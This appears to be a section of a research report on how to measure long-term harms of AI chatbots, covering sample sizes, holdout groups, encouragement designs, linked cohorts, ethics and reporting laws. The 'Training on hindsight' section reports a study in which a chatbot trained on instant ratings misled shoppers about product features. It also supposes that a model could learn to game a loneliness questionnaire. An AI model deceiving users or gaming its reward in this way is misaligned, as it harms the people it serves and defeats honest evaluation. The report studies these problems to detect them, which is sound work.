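### Choosing outcomes before seeing the data

An analyst who examines twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20), even if the chatbot has no effect. A company could also examine twenty outcomes and publish only the three that improved. Publishing an analysis plan before anyone sees the data guards against both. For the French trial, *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) names life satisfaction, loneliness and mood as the main outcomes, sorts the measures into three families and sets a stricter test within each.

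The plan should include things people can count, such as dinners eaten alone. It should also include recording people's goals at the start, because those goals are needed to judge a case like Tom's.

Researchers also need to track outcomes that chatbots should not affect, for comparison. Suppose that heavy chatbot users have 8% more diagnoses of depression than light users, and also 8% more diagnoses of ingrown toenails. Chatbots do not cause ingrown toenails, so both gaps may exist because heavy users go to the doctor more often. In a randomised trial, a gap in ingrown toenail diagnoses would suggest a problem with the assignment or the follow-up.

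### How many people a study needs

By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size (80% power). For an effect of d standard deviations,

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that match those two percentages. An effect of 0.06 SD needs about 4,400 people per group, and an effect half that size needs four times as many.

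Rare events need far more people. If a share p₁ of one group has a crisis and a share p₂ of the other,

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Researchers need about 86,000 people per group to detect a rise from 0.5% to 0.6% in the share of people admitted to hospital for a mental health crisis. With 4,400 per group, they would expect 22 admissions in one group and 26 in the other, a difference that often arises by chance.

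Experiments can't detect some effects on rare outcomes such as suicide. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, an experiment would have to follow 18 million people per group for a year to detect a 10% rise. Detecting the 1% rise imagined in the previous section would take 1.75 billion per group, nearly twice the number of people who use ChatGPT in a week. Researchers would instead have to study more common events that often come before a suicide, such as hospital admissions for self-harm.

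Drop-out raises all these numbers. If 20% of participants drop out, researchers have to recruit 5,500 people per group instead of 4,400, or 107,000 instead of 86,000. If the drop-out rate is as high as in Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI cohort, they have to recruit almost 12,000 per group instead of 4,400.

Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias that drop-out can create, and this bias especially affects estimates of rare events. Suppose that 0.5% of each group has a crisis and a fifth of each group drops out. If one group loses 20% of its people in crisis and the other loses 40%, the recorded rates among those who remain will be 0.5% and 0.375%. The difference created by drop-out is then larger than the real difference the researchers were looking for.

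A well-funded academic team can recruit enough people to study loneliness, as the French trial showed, but not enough to study crises. Providers can run studies that large. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used two experiments on the Chinese app WeChat, each with more than a million users. National health registers also cover millions of people, and they record hospital admissions even for patients who would not have answered a survey. A study of crises usually needs data from both, because providers don't have records of admissions and registers don't record chatbot use.

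### Long-term holdout groups

A holdout group is a random set of users who do not receive a product change. For example, a company that plans to give its chatbot a warmer tone could keep the old tone for 1% of its users for a year. It would send the same questionnaire to random samples of both groups at the start and every few months afterward. The difference between the groups' answers estimates how the warmer tone affected people who already used the product. The main weakness is that both groups still have a chatbot, so the comparison cannot show whether people would be better off without one.

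Waiting a year to measure outcomes is worthwhile because effects can reverse. Sigerson and colleagues describe how Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

The workshop's participants considered such reversals rare. In 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data 95% of the time. However, Netflix based those decisions on its own business measures, and two months is still short. The participants also said reversals were more common when a company changed the quality of its content, and an update that makes a chatbot more flattering fits that description.

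Companies would like to avoid the wait by using a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts the long-term result. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. For loneliness, the obvious surrogate is how lonely someone feels right after a conversation, which could be misleading. The woman in the earlier example felt 7 points less lonely after each evening's conversation, but her loneliness slowly rose over the month.

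### Encouragement designs

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly prompt some people to use a product more, without forcing them. They measure use and outcomes in everyone, then scale up the result as in the deactivation experiments:

effect of use = effect of the prompt ÷ change in use

Suppose a company offers a random half of its users a free month of voice conversations. Half of those who get the offer begin talking to the chatbot about personal matters on most days, compared with 20% of the others. Three months later, the group with the offer is 0.018 SD lonelier on average. The effect on someone who talks because of the offer is

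0.018 / (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.06 SD

The French trial was essentially of this kind, because Fréget and colleagues asked people to talk to an AI every day but could not make them do it.

The calculation assumes that the prompt affects people only by changing their chatbot use. A banner reading "Feeling lonely?" would break that assumption, because it could make people feel lonelier without changing their use. Weak prompts also require very large samples. In the example, researchers have to detect an effect of 0.018 SD rather than 0.06 SD, which takes about 48,000 people per group.

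The main weakness is that the result applies only to people whose behaviour the prompt changes. A man who already talks to the chatbot every night will do so with or without a free month, so his data don't help researchers estimate the effect of use. To study heavy users, researchers could encourage them to use the chatbot less, for example by offering a randomly chosen half of them a tool that closes the app at midnight.

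### Staggered launches

A company releasing a product in many places can choose the order at random. For example, a school version of a chatbot might reach a third of schools in September, a third in January and the rest the following September. Researchers can then compare schools that have it with schools still waiting. Economists made a similar comparison to study Facebook's arrival at American colleges, although Facebook did not choose its colleges at random.

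This estimates the effect of making the product available to a whole community, including pupils who never use it but whose friends do. An experiment that assigns one pupil at a time would miss that. The price is a larger sample, because pupils at the same school resemble one another. If 5% of the variation in loneliness lies between schools and each school has 200 pupils in the study, the researchers need

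1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05 ≈ 11

times as many pupils as before. For an effect of 0.06 SD, that means about 48,000 pupils, or 240 schools, in each group. The chief weakness is that the comparison ends when the last school gets the product, perhaps before slow harms appear. Pupils at the waiting schools can also use a rival chatbot in the meantime.

### Cohorts linked to records

To build a linked cohort, researchers ask a random sample of people for permission to combine their chatbot logs with their school marks, prescriptions and hospital admissions, including records from before they started using AI. The researchers then compare how outcomes change among people who use chatbots in different ways. Since companies own most of the logs, Mitchell and colleagues point to projects in which users donate copies of their conversations.

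The estimate measures an association between use and outcome, and its main weakness is confounding. Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for random assignment, even with excellent data. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora. When researchers checked a range of observational methods against it, the methods often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. It is therefore worth adding a random element to the cohort, such as the midnight tool, and following everyone through their records. People who refuse permission may also differ from those who agree.

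### Delayed tests and questions about regret

To detect lost skills, researchers can repeat the experiments that compared practising with and without AI, but hold the supervised test months later instead of straight afterwards. This estimates how much of any difference in learning lasts. It also needs fairly few pupils. Detecting a loss of 0.19 SD, as found among the Turkish pupils with GPT Base, takes about 440 pupils per group, or 1,700 if half the loss has faded by the time of the test. Both figures rise if researchers assign whole classes instead of individual pupils. The main weakness is that pupils in both groups may use other chatbots before the test, or have a teacher who goes over the topic again.

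Researchers can track the outcomes of chatbot advice by asking users about regret. A company would randomly assign users to one of two versions of its chatbot, select conversations about a decision, and write to those users four weeks later to ask what they did, how it turned out and whether they would want the same advice again. It would use the difference between the two groups' answers to estimate how the versions compare once people have seen some of the consequences.

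If one version leaves 10% of people with regrets and the other 12%, the company needs about 3,800 answers per version to detect the difference. If one person in five replies, it has to contact about 19,000 people per version. The main weakness is that people can only regret what they know about, and those who took the worst advice may not reply. The question may also create some regret, because it prompts people to look for a mistake.

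### Matching designs to the reasons for silence

| Why harmed users say nothing | Design best able to find the harm | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| They like the effect | Long-term holdout group | Time with friends, set against the goals people had at the start |
| They do not notice it | Delayed test without the AI | What people can still do unaided |
| They do not connect it with the AI | Encouragement design | Loneliness and sleep in everyone, whatever they blame |
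| They cannot report it | Cohort linked to records | Hospital admissions, deaths, school absence |

None of these would reliably find the man who lost part of his pension, because that requires someone to check the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, suggest that software could pick out conversations on legal, medical or financial topics and experts could judge a small sample. This would show how often the answers were wrong, but not how many people acted on them.

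### Training on hindsight

Follow-up answers could also replace some of the instant ratings used in training. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, notes that longer-term outcomes are hard to turn into training signals because they take weeks to arrive and a company can't ethically let thousands of people act on bad advice to see what happens.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the outcomes instead. In its main setting, a simulated customer with a particular need, such as a television with 8K resolution, talked to an online shop's chatbot. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. In ordinary training, the customer judged the chatbot as soon as the conversation ended. In hindsight training, the customer gave feedback only after another model had worked out whether the purchase met the need.

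As the chatbot trained on instant feedback, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. In one case it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained with hindsight said truthfully that none of the options had it.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other.

| | Trained on instant feedback | Trained on hindsight |
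|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the purchase met the need | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, judged by who returned the item | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by instant ratings would have seen no real difference, and might have released the one that misled people. Hindsight ratings help because a chatbot's sales talk can inflate a customer's expectations but cannot change the simulated result.

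Whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to simulate, but nobody can yet reliably simulate how a year of evening conversations with a chatbot will affect a particular widower. A simulator would need real outcome data to learn this. Training on outcomes is also risky because a chatbot rewarded for users' scores on a loneliness questionnaire may learn to change their answers without making them less lonely. Liang and colleagues did not test for this. A sensible precaution would be to keep some measures out of training, such as how often users eat dinner alone, and check whether they improve too.

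### Models that change during the study

A year-long study of ChatGPT would almost certainly cover several models. Companies often keep updating the product while the holdout group stays on the old version, so the comparison measures only the combined effect of the updates. If one update makes users 0.05 SD lonelier and the next makes them 0.03 SD less lonely, the comparison shows a rise of only 0.02 SD. Detecting a rise that small takes about 39,000 people per group, and even then the company would not learn that the first update raised loneliness by 0.05 SD.

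A provider can run a separate holdout for each major update or freeze one version for everyone in the study. Freezing gives a clear result for one model, but that model may be retired before publication, and participants stuck with an old model may switch to a competitor. Outside researchers usually have to accept model changes and record which model each person used each day. Their result then describes a year of using whatever the company offered, which is what most users experience.

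### The ethics of withholding and encouraging

Researchers could test a break reminder by withholding it from a random half of long conversations, which puts hardly anyone at risk. Withholding an alert about self-harm could lead to a death, so they could instead compare two versions of the alert or, if the company cannot give it to everyone at once, randomize the order in which users get it.

Since the French trial, researchers can no longer tell volunteers that a daily personal conversation with an AI is harmless, so encouraging use is harder to justify. Encouraging people to use chatbots less raises fewer worries, though someone who relies on one in a crisis would need another source of help. Any study that asks about suicidal thoughts also needs staff who read the answers promptly and can respond.

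Researchers can use simulated users to study harms that are too dangerous to test on people. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these simulations become unrealistic over long periods and cannot reveal risks that are absent from the model's training data.

A study that links people's chatbot conversations to their medical records needs their consent, even though platforms rarely ask permission before testing a new layout. People often tell a chatbot far more than they expected to when they signed the consent form, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants change what they allow as the study goes on.

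### Who could run and publish the work

Providers have the users and the logs, and some have published uncomfortable results. Phang and colleagues released OpenAI's analysis of its heaviest voice users. But a company can stop a study whose results it dislikes, as school districts allege Meta did with Project Mercury. The safest arrangement is probably the one Meta accepted for its 2020 election study, which gave outside academics the final say.

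Universities and health agencies could run linked cohorts and delayed tests on their own. They would need a provider's help to run holdout groups, because only the provider controls which users get which version of the chatbot.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want providers to publish regular transparency reports, as social media companies do. A company would define each kind of harmful output and report how often it occurred and how well the company's countermeasures worked. These reports would not cover what happened to the people who received the outputs, but a regulator could ask for outcome measures in the same format.

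### What the law requires

Several of the reporting duties begin only when somebody recognises an incident. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one aim is to help authorities spot harmful patterns early. But a provider has to report only after it becomes aware of an incident and finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it, and a slow rise in loneliness would rarely meet either condition.

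Using a chatbot for companionship is not in itself on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents. The Commission had planned for Article 73 to apply from August 2026. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that an amending law has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. This presumably delays most of the reporting as well.

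The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It would not normally cover a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, or a slight increase in loneliness among a million users. Members of the public can also send reports, but the state doesn't have to review them. The reports are exempt from public records requests, although the state will publish a report on the incidents starting in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025).

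The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report every year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for suicidal thoughts. The reports cannot include anything else. If a company's referrals double, readers won't be able to tell whether more users were in crisis or the software got better at detecting them, or what happened to users after the referral.

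A newer Californian law, SB 1119, goes further for children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* adds that operators must assess the risks to children every year and submit to independent audits, so these checks are required even if nobody has reported an incident. The audits check whether a company complies with the law but don't measure how its users are doing.

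The FTC came closest to asking about outcomes. In September 2025 it ordered several companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers. It can issue such orders without accusing a company of wrongdoing, so it did not have to wait for an incident. But the orders only require companies to describe the monitoring they already do, so a company that does none can comply by saying so.
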